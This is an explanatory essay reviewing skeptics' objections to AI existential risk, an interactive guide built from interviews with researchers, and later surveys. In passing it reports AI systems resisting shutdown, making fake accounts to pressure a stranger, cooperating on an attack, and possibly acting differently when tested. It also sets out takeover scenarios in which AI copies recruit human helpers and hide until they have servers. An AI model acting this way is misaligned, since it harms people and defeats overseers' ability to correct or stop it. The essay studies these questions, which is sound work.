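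AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to persuasion. Where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy will stop matching the original within about a second, so a machine could not work out exactly what to say to someone by simulating their brain. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI makes one remark and foresees a long chain of consequences. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries depend on such stories, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

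The best reply is that an AI can correct its course as it goes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system, in a predictable upright position. It also notes that the simple form of the objection would rule out human planning too. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly argued that the better you can control an outcome, the less you need a long-range forecast. People, for example, drove many species to extinction without being able to forecast next month's weather.

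Another interviewee said that humans have not become more intelligent in the past 10,000 years and owe their power to organizing in large groups. The interviewee argued that a single superintelligence would lose to humanity because it would have no civilization behind it.

Patel (2026) makes a newer version of this argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

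The weak point of the interviewee's argument is its assumption that there would be only one machine. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined AI systems no more capable than people. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, and Karnofsky estimated that its developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to buy more hardware. The steam engine example fits this scenario well, because Britain's advantage came from having many inventors. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

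Karnofsky assumed that the copies in his scenario would share a goal and work together against people, and he left the reasons for other essays. The OpenAI agents that organized themselves on a message board in July 2026 show that copies can cooperate without permission, although many of them did not join the attack. The interviewee's argument is still a good one against a lone machine, but it gives little reason for reassurance once businesses are running millions of AI workers.

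Several objections concerned the limits of computer hardware and the cost of running it. Transistors are approaching the size at which quantum effects interfere with them, and new chips get much of their extra speed by using more electricity. One person doubted that silicon could ever run something as complex as a human mind without enormous amounts of power. Another granted that AGI might run on a supercomputer drawing megawatts, but asked who could afford that when the computer could be doing something else.

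At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs $100 an hour, less than many lawyers charge. A system that did a good lawyer's work could cover its electricity bill, though not necessarily the cost of its chips. Companies have proved willing to buy the chips too. According to Matthews in *The AI people have been right a lot*, AI infrastructure spending was on track, as of April 2026, to reach $650–700 billion for the year. A well-known 2024 forecast, which many people found extreme, had predicted $520 billion.

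Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. AI Impacts collected estimates ranging from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, depending largely on whether a model must include only neurons or every moving molecule. An ordinary graphics card exceeds the lowest estimate, but no computer on Earth could reach the highest. Most of these estimates are for imitating a brain, and language models learned to do professional work without imitating one. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows intelligence at low power.

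The hardware objection is much stronger against an overnight takeover than against a slower one. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and for now they need human workers. This would slow down an AI that had to build its own hardware more than one that could use the data centers companies are already building.

One interviewee also thought that an AI could not get the money to expand. The interviewee argued that robbing banks would take social engineering, such as phoning an employee and winning them over, and found it far-fetched that an AI would do this or hire an actor to do it. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems can hold a phone conversation. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 also made fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

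Some interviewees doubted that an AI without a body could do much physical harm. One said that an AI on the internet could not destroy their desk. Another thought a machine that could only steal money and crash Netflix was in a way less dangerous than a person with a gun. When Trötzmüller suggested that an AI could hire people online, the reply was that someone would find out, and that the AI would have to persuade people to risk their lives.

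Karnofsky replied by imagining a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. Their distance would not be very reassuring, because they could recruit allies, earn money and take control of robots and military equipment. Most of the people they hired would not need to risk their lives or know who was paying them, since renting a server or forwarding a package is ordinary work. The skeptics are right that each extra helper increases the chance of discovery, which makes a takeover by AIs without bodies harder but not impossible.

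In the post's most technical objection, one interviewee argued that a system could not learn to avoid being switched off unless its training penalized it for being switched off, and that designers could leave out the training runs in which it was switched off.

For example, the coffee-fetching robot scores 1 for success and loses 0.01 if it disables the switch. If the designers discard every run in which someone presses the switch, and the robot otherwise always succeeds, it averages 1.00 on the remaining runs if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables the switch. Training would then favor leaving the switch alone.

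This objection answers the toy version of the problem, but it is less convincing for a system that has learned about the world from text, because such a system can work out that it won't finish a task if someone turns it off. The interviewee denied that staying on could even be a step in an AI's plan under anything like current methods. The shutdown experiments of 2025 are strong evidence against that claim, although clearer instructions stopped some of the models from resisting shutdown.

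Other interviewees trusted ordinary security to keep the off switch working. Karnofsky conceded that if people recognized an attack early, they could shut down the few sites that held most of the servers. He expected hostile AI systems to behave well until they had servers elsewhere, perhaps rented for them by human allies. The agents that caused the incidents of 2026 did not wait nearly that long, and people found out what they had done.

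**Wisdom.** Some interviewees expected a superintelligent AI to think about morality, understand the value of life and see why it should not exterminate humanity. Others expected it to pick up some human morality from its training material. The second expectation has held up fairly well, since most current language models are reasonably well behaved.

But understanding morality does not guarantee acting on it. A skilled con artist, for example, understands well what victims value. The UK testers found a similar gap between knowledge and action in Claude Mythos 5, which often called such attacks harmful but made them anyway. More intelligence might close that gap, but the interviewees gave no reason to expect it to.

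Two headings in Part 1 are odd reasons for thinking the risk implausible. One is that alignment is impossible, which would make AGI more dangerous. The other is that civilization will collapse before anyone can build AGI, in which case humanity would avoid this danger only because another disaster came first.

### Objections to the movement

AI safety could get too much of the movement's money even if AGI is a real threat. The value of spending another million dollars on AI safety depends on how large the risk is, how much of it the work can remove, and what else the money could do. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks more research would not reduce it at all should spend the money on something else. Most of the objections in Part 2 are of this kind. They are about people and budgets, and would apply even if every premise about AI were true. The exceptions include the claims that the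 risk is vanishingly small and that AGI is a long way off.

Some interviewees trusted the people already working on AI safety. One called them amazing and had "a lot of faith in them". A commenter who encouraged people to enter the field had noticed that this trust kept people out even when they rejected nearly all the other objections. Another worry was that the movement pushed people toward AI safety when there were few jobs, and that some of them felt guilty for not finding one.

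Other interviewees doubted that the work did any good. One had a background in international development, where appealing ideas without evidence tend to fail, and had seen no clear account of how the research would reduce the risk. Another argued that small institutes could not contribute much because they lacked access to the leading companies' models, so donors should try to influence those companies. That person was disputing strategy and may have been very worried about AI. A third objected to prizes of thousands of dollars for imagining future worlds with AI when the same money could save children's lives.

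Several skeptics distrusted how the community had reached its conclusions. They mentioned the status that came with working on AI risk, and compared AI safety researchers to medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying. One said the arguments seemed to trace back to a few thinkers, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that people outside the movement did not seem to arrive at them independently.

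People's motives for holding a belief can't show that it is false, but it matters whether they reached it independently. If a thousand people believe something because they read the same two authors, their agreement adds little to what those authors said. The objection about independence was already partly wrong in 2022, because Stuart Russell had reached similar conclusions from within academic computer science. It is weaker now that Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher from outside the movement, also takes the risk seriously.

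Of these objections, the demand for evidence has changed the most. Interviewees called the scenarios a case of Pascal's mugging, an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by enormous stakes. They said that the probabilities people quoted were only beliefs, and one asked for specific examples of AI that had gone wrong. The incidents of 2026 now provide many such examples. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) argues that the evidence on timelines has also shifted, because the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every three months and customers' spending on AI was growing rapidly. Yarrow Bouchard, a frequent skeptic on the movement's forum, replied that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it, and that narrow AI can make money too.

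Neither measure shows that AI would kill anyone. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees wanted factual evidence and observed that AI had not eradicated humanity yet. Evidence of that kind would come too late to be useful, so people must rely on weaker evidence, such as how systems behave when they don't detect that they are being tested.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, had similar objections at an effective altruism conference in 2015, where he feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting people from global poverty and animal welfare. He had also assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream scientists and insurers would be preparing for it. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees was similarly reassured by the lack of public alarm. In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had been wrong about how important AI would become, though he did not adopt any particular view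 of its dangers. He now works for one of the movement's large funders, and one interviewee had wanted that funder to justify its growing spending on AI safety.

The comments on *The AI people have been right a lot* show that people can change their minds about AI and still object to the movement. One reader accepted that the AI safety community had been right about AI progress but doubted that it had reduced the risk. The reader could not name a breakthrough in alignment from the community's research organizations and thought companies would have studied their models' inner workings anyway, because customers don't want a black box.

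Others answered that the movement had helped staff government safety institutes and independent evaluators. One defender of its record suggested a stronger criticism, that early AI safety advocates may have sped up the race by helping to bring DeepMind's founders together and get OpenAI started. If so, the movement could have increased the danger even if it was right about it.

### Later collections

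The *AI risk skepticism* page on the EA Forum, the movement's online forum, lists posts on the subject up to July 2026. It does not sort them by objection, and it includes replies to skeptics. Votes give some idea of which posts readers valued. Nuño Sempere's personal list of doubts from January 2023 has 442 points, compared with 293 for Trötzmüller's post. The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of skeptics, because three people, Vasco Grilo, Bouchard and a pseudonymous writer called titotal, posted about 45 of them.

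The later posts often develop at length what Trötzmüller's interviewees said in a few sentences. *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024) collects essays by one writer, titotal. The first argues that adding constraints to an AI's goal lets developers make subjugating humanity as hard for it as they like, which is a more careful version of the claim that alignment is easy. Titotal also wrote about whether the tiny robots in some takeover stories could work and about the limits of computational science, both of which bear on what a superintelligence could physically do.

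By 2025 much of the skeptical writing was about timelines. *Skepticism about near-term AGI* collects forum posts on that subject alone, and titotal's critique of the forecasts in *AI 2027* is one of the most popular recent entries on the forum's longer list. This skepticism is narrower than the kind Trötzmüller recorded, because someone can think AGI is decades away and still expect it to be dangerous. Grilo has taken a more direct position on the danger, betting €10,000 that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027.

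## Turning the objections into an interactive walkthrough

A busy researcher won't read all eighty-three transcripts. Trötzmüller and Gates designed the February 2023 walkthrough to replicate the experience of an interview. The reader goes through the risk argument one step at a time and reads replies only to the objections they choose. Trötzmüller explained that an ordinary article covering the same material would have been quite long.

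The two took most of the objections and replies directly from Gates's interviews and concentrated on the ones that came up most often. They wrote for AI researchers but found that the text suited general readers too, since the classic risk arguments require little knowledge of current AI research. It has five chapters:

1. When developers will build generally capable AI
2. The alignment problem
3. Instrumental incentives
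4. Threat models, or how AI might be dangerous
5. Pursuing safety work

Each chapter opens with an argument, and the reader clicks to agree or disagree. Readers who disagree get a menu of objections, each linked to a short article of possible counterarguments. After reading the article, they mark whether the counterarguments seem plausible and return to the chapter's opening page. They can move on to the next chapter at any time, and the table of contents shows where they have agreed and disagreed.

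Trötzmüller and Gates kept the whole text in a Google Doc, with special code to mark the structure, and software turned it into a website, so they could revise a reply by editing a paragraph. They also offered the system to anyone who wanted to explain something else, such as biosecurity or an ethical argument.

### One reader's path

A researcher might expect AGI but trust engineers to test it. This reader would agree in the first chapter that generally capable systems are coming, then disagree with the alignment argument in the second and pick "test before deploying" from the menu. That option is a version of the third most common reason interviewees gave for rejecting the argument.

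The next page is an article of counterarguments. The usual reply to this objection is that testers can't easily tell a system that behaves well from one that only appears to. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years while the sport was cracking down on drugs.

That reply is much more convincing to someone who already accepts that a system might have a reason to deceive its testers. But the article doesn't cover these instrumental incentives until the next chapter, the third. A live interviewer can raise the later point early, while the article has to either explain it here or leave out its best argument.

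A reader might find the reply implausible because they think more realistic tests would expose a deceptive system. The walkthrough offers no further reply to this. The reader marks the reply as implausible, returns to the start of the chapter, and either chooses another objection or continues.

Readers can leave comments, which appear publicly at the end of the guide. Shortly after the launch, one person got an error message when trying to comment on the page about testing. Michael Keenan, who built the site with Trötzmüller, fixed the error within a few hours.

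The fourth chapter is a short interlude without counterarguments, though Trötzmüller and Gates said they might expand it. This gap is unfortunate because many of Trötzmüller's 22 skeptics had argued that even a hostile AI would fail to overpower humanity, and a reader who shares that doubt will find no reply here.

The last chapter is about working on safety. In *Interviews*, people who were not interested in alignment research said they had other priorities and skills, were not at the forefront of such work, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. A counterargument can supply examples, but it can't change a researcher's skills. Almost all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

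The guide ends with a chart comparing the reader's answers with the average visitor's. This comparison could easily mislead a skeptic, because the makers first released the guide to the effective altruism and alignment communities. Suppose 80 of the first 100 visitors came from those communities and 95% of them accepted the alignment argument, while the other 20 were researchers who accepted it at the 58% rate from the interviews. About 88 of the 100 would accept it. A researcher who disagreed would appear to be in a minority of one in eight, although about two in five of the interviewed researchers never accepted the argument.

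Trötzmüller and Gates did not publish visitor totals or poll results. One commenter, Peter Slattery, suggested that they show how many people had completed the guide and give the final results as percentages. Slattery found the guide more engaging than other presentations of the arguments, but thought it was probably not worth improving further until it had more users.

The missing results would have been useful because visitors could rate the reply to each objection they picked, which the interview studies never systematically asked people to do. If most people who picked "test before deploying" had found the reply implausible, it would have been clear which article to rewrite. A high rating would have meant less, since a reader can find a reply plausible and still keep the objection.

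### What does not fit in a menu

The computational neuroscientist accepted the alignment argument but worried about who would control such a system. The website would have recorded little of this beyond a click on "agree", because its menu of objections is for people who disagree. Interviewees who called the argument both valid and invalid would have had to choose one answer.

Putting common objections first was sensible for a short guide, but rare objections can also be good. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees argued that designers could avoid shutdown resistance by leaving out the training runs in which someone switched the system off. This objection is more precise than most of the popular ones, but a list chosen by frequency would probably omit it.

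Menu entries also have to be short. The most common kind of objection to the alignment argument, that normal development will solve the problem, covered several beliefs about who would solve it and how. In a single article, a writer has to guess which one the reader holds or answer all of them briefly.

The format also favors objections that the authors could answer. Each entry leads to counterarguments, so including an objection that Gates couldn't answer would have meant admitting that on its page. This is reasonable for outreach, but it makes the menu a poor guide to which objections are strongest.

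In the interviews, researchers could respond to the interviewer's replies and sometimes change the interviewer's thinking. Gates wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the conversations revealed many gaps in Gates's own models. Gates also thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, know the arguments fairly well, and have the status of a Stanford postdoc. A website can present the same arguments, but readers who disagree can't discuss them with a friendly interviewer.

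### The makers' doubts

Gates thought the content was clear and comprehensive. Trötzmüller liked the design but thought parts of the arguments could be more rigorous.

Both also doubted that an interactive guide was the best way to reach researchers. They said readers could choose from only a few options and would then get "lots of text trying to counter their arguments". Trötzmüller reported that they wondered whether this might make some readers resistant, and whether the harm might outweigh the benefits.

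A separate pilot project gave them some reason to worry. Gates's organization asked AI researchers to spend five hours reading AI safety material and answering questions about it. Of the 28 who finished, eight seemed pretty or highly interested in alignment afterward, but two seemed actively aggravated, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. Gates wanted a better ratio before taking the project further.

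The walkthrough would annoy people less than five hours of assigned reading, because they can close a website. But people who close a website rarely explain why, so the walkthrough could have put off a fair number of readers without its makers noticing.

In a follow-up five to six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 people who replied (51%) said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. There are no comparable figures for the walkthrough. Gates conceded that the organization had never completed an impact assessment of its work.

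### Other ways to answer objections

Trötzmüller and Gates let another project, Stampy, reuse their text. Volunteers built Stampy's website, AISafety.info, around questions and answers, so visitors don't have to go through an argument in order. In *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, the AISafety.info team invited feedback on the answers and said a planned redesign would make a chatbot specializing in AI alignment more prominent.

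A chatbot lets people state an objection in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes one that searches a selected collection of AI safety articles and blog posts for passages relevant to the question, then has a language model summarize them with links to the sources. The team warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up, but readers can check the links.

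This method still favors one side if most of the collection comes from people who take the risk seriously. A skeptic then gets a summary of what the other side has written. Unusual objections may also go unanswered, because the program looks for the most similar passages it has, and those may address a more familiar objection instead.

People's questions to a chatbot could become a catalog of objections, and a more natural one than answers to an interviewer's script. The early records were not much use for this because most of the early use came from the site's own developers, according to *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a review of about two months of screen recordings. A team member once estimated that the project's websites had about 20,000 unique visitors a month, but that figure doesn't show how many were skeptics or what they made of the answers. The copyright line on the front page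 of AISafety.info runs to 2026, which suggests the project was still going.

Fixed answers remain common too. Keep the Future Human, an interactive site that warns about losing control of AI, has a page on whether people could just turn a system off. Its answer is that AI may become no easier to turn off than social media or the internet, and that "in the right circumstances" current systems consistently deceive people and try to avoid shutdown. The page doesn't describe those circumstances, which a skeptic would want to know because clearer instructions stopped the behavior in some experiments.

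Some other designs give skeptics' objections more space. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* follows each argument with selected counterarguments and invites readers to comment and vote. This makes it easier to see where an argument is weak, though AI Impacts still chooses which counterarguments to include.

*Your Outlier Opinions on AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), asked participants for opinions about AI that they thought others in the group would be least likely to share. Participants submitted their own statements through Pol.is, an online deliberation tool, instead of choosing from a fixed list, and voted anonymously on other people's. This could bring out rare objections that a menu based on frequency leaves out. But nobody has to answer the statements, so this format would work better for finding objections than for replying to them.

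The debate website Kialo has a tree of claims about AI risk, with supporting and opposing points under each claim. Unlike the walkthrough, a tree can include replies to replies, and a reader can keep opening branches until there are none left.

One writer spent much of 2023 to 2025 on an AI risk explainer with a similar structure, then abandoned it. It was meant to solve the same problem as the walkthrough. Few people want to read a long explainer, but a short one may leave out a skeptic's particular objection, and the skeptic may then reject the entire argument. The writer put short claims on the page and folded the details inside them, so readers could expand the claims they doubted.

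Many readers of early drafts wanted ordinary prose instead of the interactive format. The writer heard very little praise for the format, though one test reader later reported liking it. The writer suspected that readers found it tiring to decide whether to open each section. The format worked even less well on phones, because their screens were too narrow for several levels of indentation.

Some topics also belonged in more than one place. Consciousness, for example, came up in arguments about whether AI could be intelligent and whether it could have a will of its own. The walkthrough has the same problem with testing, which is an objection to the alignment argument, but the best reply to it comes from the chapter on incentives.

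This is weak evidence against interactive formats in general. The feedback came from a few draft readers, and the writer, who admitted to disliking writing, may have produced a text that readers would have had trouble with in any format. Readers of the walkthrough also make fewer decisions, since each chapter has one main question. But the writer noted that argument mapping had interested Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, in 1962 and had remained niche ever since.

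General-purpose chatbots can now hold much of the conversation that the walkthrough could only imitate. A reader who thinks realistic tests would catch a deceptive system can say so and get an answer to that point. A menu still has the advantage of showing everyone the same objections and replies, which makes it possible to compare readers and to correct a bad answer for all of them at once.

### Back to conversations

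Arkose, the successor to Gates's field-building organization, took over the interview pages, including the walkthrough. Gates had written in the retrospective that one-on-one conversations offered "an unparalleled degree of personalization", and Arkose put much of its effort into such conversations.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 machine learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, a little shorter than Gates's interviews. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. The callers introduced the risks, discussed research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs or funding.

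Of those who gave feedback immediately after the call, 78% (about 126 people) said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback. If the call made no difference to anyone else, the share falls to about 41%, which would still be a good result for a single conversation. These answers were also self-reports to the organization that had just offered to help.

Calls cost far more per person than a website. In its final appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000 to keep going for a year, during which it expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls. That is roughly $250 to $670 per call, not counting the funds it already had. Several funders said that Arkose fell just short of their standard.

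Arkose closed in June 2025. When a commenter asked why the feedback from participants had not persuaded funders, Arkose replied that funders had said very little. It guessed that funders might fear that outreach that went badly would make senior researchers less interested in safety. Trötzmüller and Gates had much the same worry about their website.

Arkose expected its online resources to stay available with fewer updates. An archived copy of *Interviews* still lists the walkthrough. The walkthrough's replies date from two years before the blackmail and shutdown experiments, which gave both sides new results to argue about.

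## Which objections recur in other surveys and collections

Gates and Trötzmüller both gathered objections by interviewing people, and they later worked on the same website, so their catalogs are a weak check on each other. Others have collected objections from different groups, through questionnaires, or from skeptics' published writing. An objection that appears in all of these collections is probably not a product of one interviewer's script. But this holds only if the collections are separate, and several of them share people, questions or texts.

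### Optimists and insiders

In 2019, three years before Gates's interviews, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI: the computer scientists Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, and the economist Robin Hanson. The results came out in 2020. All five expected AI to improve gradually, and several expected people to fix problems as they appeared. Shah, who gave this as the main reason for optimism, argued that with gradual progress, systems will fail in small ways before any fails in a way that could cause extinction, and developers will learn from the small failures. Gates's interviewees raised much the same objection when they said that normal development would solve the problem, but Shah added that it would be worrying if AI could go from roughly human ability to thousands of times that in one step.

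Hanson argued that when to prepare for general AI depends on whether it arrives in a single leap or through many small advances. If the average wait is two centuries and the leap could come in any year, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, and Hanson agreed that a half-percent chance of it happening next year would be a reason to prepare. If it comes through many small advances, the wait will be close to two centuries, perhaps 10% more or less, and preparation can start later. Hanson thought the second case more likely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The weak point is the two-century estimate, because gradual progress makes the date predictable only to someone who knows how much progress is still needed, and forecasters have since had to move their dates much closer.

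Christiano argued more generally that many research problems look hopeless at first but are solved after about ten years of work, so early failures on AI safety don't show that it is unusually hard.

AI Impacts noticed that few of these reasons depended on technical knowledge of AI safety. An economist or a sociologist might be better than a safety researcher at judging whether companies will correct a faulty system or patch it and release it again. Shah and Christiano both said that evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is evidence of that kind, and it favors the optimists.

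But these optimists were not skeptics in the way most of Trötzmüller's interviewees were. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention, which, as one commenter pointed out, leaves about a 10% chance that it won't be. This is twice the median probability machine learning researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome in the 2016 survey, though the questions differed.

Euan McLean's 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, went further into the field. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. (McLean counted only people who brought up a view, so the other eight may have had no objection.)

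One of the two, Alex Turner, said that the story assumed AI would behave like a literal genie that misreads every request. As a counterexample, Turner said that someone who asks a language model for a short script doesn't have to specify the operating system or forbid pointless extra features, because the model usually does what the user had in mind. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person asked for one. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and worried more about AI permanently concentrating wealth and power, which she thought was about 5% likely. So even among people who worked on AI safety, McLean found versions of two objections from Gates's interviews, that designers can get the objective right and that misuse is the bigger problem.

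McLean also asked about the movement's mistakes. Nine people thought it relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight found it too insular, and four said that too many members adopted the views of a few leading thinkers. Trötzmüller's skeptics had made all three complaints. These complaints carry more weight coming from insiders, who had accepted the conclusion and had no obvious motive to criticize the arguments for it. But McLean's question invited criticism, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which several people criticized, was available to reply. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's approach, though, saying that theory had been the best option when researchers had no capable general systems to experiment on.

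### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report more recent interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 researchers about one part of the risk argument. They asked whether AI would take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a better successor faster than the last. They had invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

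Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. People most often mentioned computing power as a limit, in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Epoch AI's October 2026 test, in which two models failed to match a recent human training method, fits this doubt well.

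Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, at least 11 people had these doubts and still ranked the risk that highly. A catalog that listed "an intelligence explosion is unlikely" as an objection to AI risk would misrepresent their views.

Academics were more skeptical than researchers at the leading companies, and each group had an explanation for the other's views. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said that colleagues might think you a crackpot for discussing an intelligence explosion. A researcher who used to work at one of the companies said that earlier objections to AI progress had turned out to be false. Some of the more skeptical participants pointed out that companies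 answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Even if these explanations are all true, they don't settle which group is right. The comparison also includes only nine academics and seven current employees of the leading companies. Field alone developed the tags for the transcripts, so the study has no measure of inter-coder reliability, and Claude sorted people's positions for the charts.

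### A questionnaire made from Gates's interviews

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field put the same list of objections to everyone, which none of these interviewers did. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship under which Field ran the survey.

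The language model Claude extracted the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews, and Field turned the most popular ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
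| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
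| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but very few of them answered. Their averages are all exact multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven. The first and third statements also need careful reading, because Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This is a stricter definition than the one in Gates's interviews, so more people would naturally think AGI is far away.

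Forty-three percent of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible. Someone could think, for instance, that the danger is real but that the best-known people warning about it exaggerate it.

Field nevertheless describes two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who agreed with one of a worldview's statements tended to agree with the others. But Field's diagram of these connections includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. The diagram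 also links statements, not people, so it can't show that respondents fell into two camps.

Field's most practical claim is that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Respondents rated their knowledge of several terms, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind Gates's second argument. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. Of those who knew that term fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

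This doesn't show that learning the terms changes people's minds. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and someone who finds the risk far-fetched has little reason to learn it. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives, though far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Each respondent read one of four short passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of familiarity would do, though.

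*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people in a Harvard audience, taken in March 2026 before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave no higher estimates of the risk than people who knew them slightly. Afterward, nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

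So a talk can change newcomers' views, at least briefly. But these attendees had chosen to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50%. People who were both unfamiliar with the arguments and dismissive of them probably didn't attend, and their absence could hide the relationship Field found.

### When researchers name their own worries

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, which asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. They answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand after trying automated methods. Only 3% gave existential risk as their main worry.

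*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Each expert picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common picks were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top concern was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

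Both results fit the 17 interviewees who told Gates that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment. The surveys also reached many people who would never agree to an hour-long interview. But neither survey asked why people were less worried about extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and regards mass disinformation as certain could reasonably name disinformation. An expert who expects a takeover in 2035 would have no reason to choose it in a question that only covers the years up to 2030. So we can't infer from the 3% how many of the other 97% reject the existential risk case.

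Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked people why they disagreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the main themes were that other AI problems mattered more and that AI could not plausibly cause extinction. This question is more useful than asking about people's biggest worry, because those answers can't be used to distinguish people who prioritize other problems from people who reject the extinction argument.

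### Objections in print

Collecting published objections avoids leading questions, since skeptics have already chosen what to say, but someone still has to choose and sort the texts. *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reviewed many articles, interviews and essays and found claims that advanced AI is too far off or impossible, that we know too little to prepare, that other problems should come first, and that people will stay in control.

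They sort these claims by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they classify every objection as an error. Some of their replies are good. For example, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine unstable enough to pursue an absurd goal could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. They reply that a system can be quite stable while pursuing a wrong goal.

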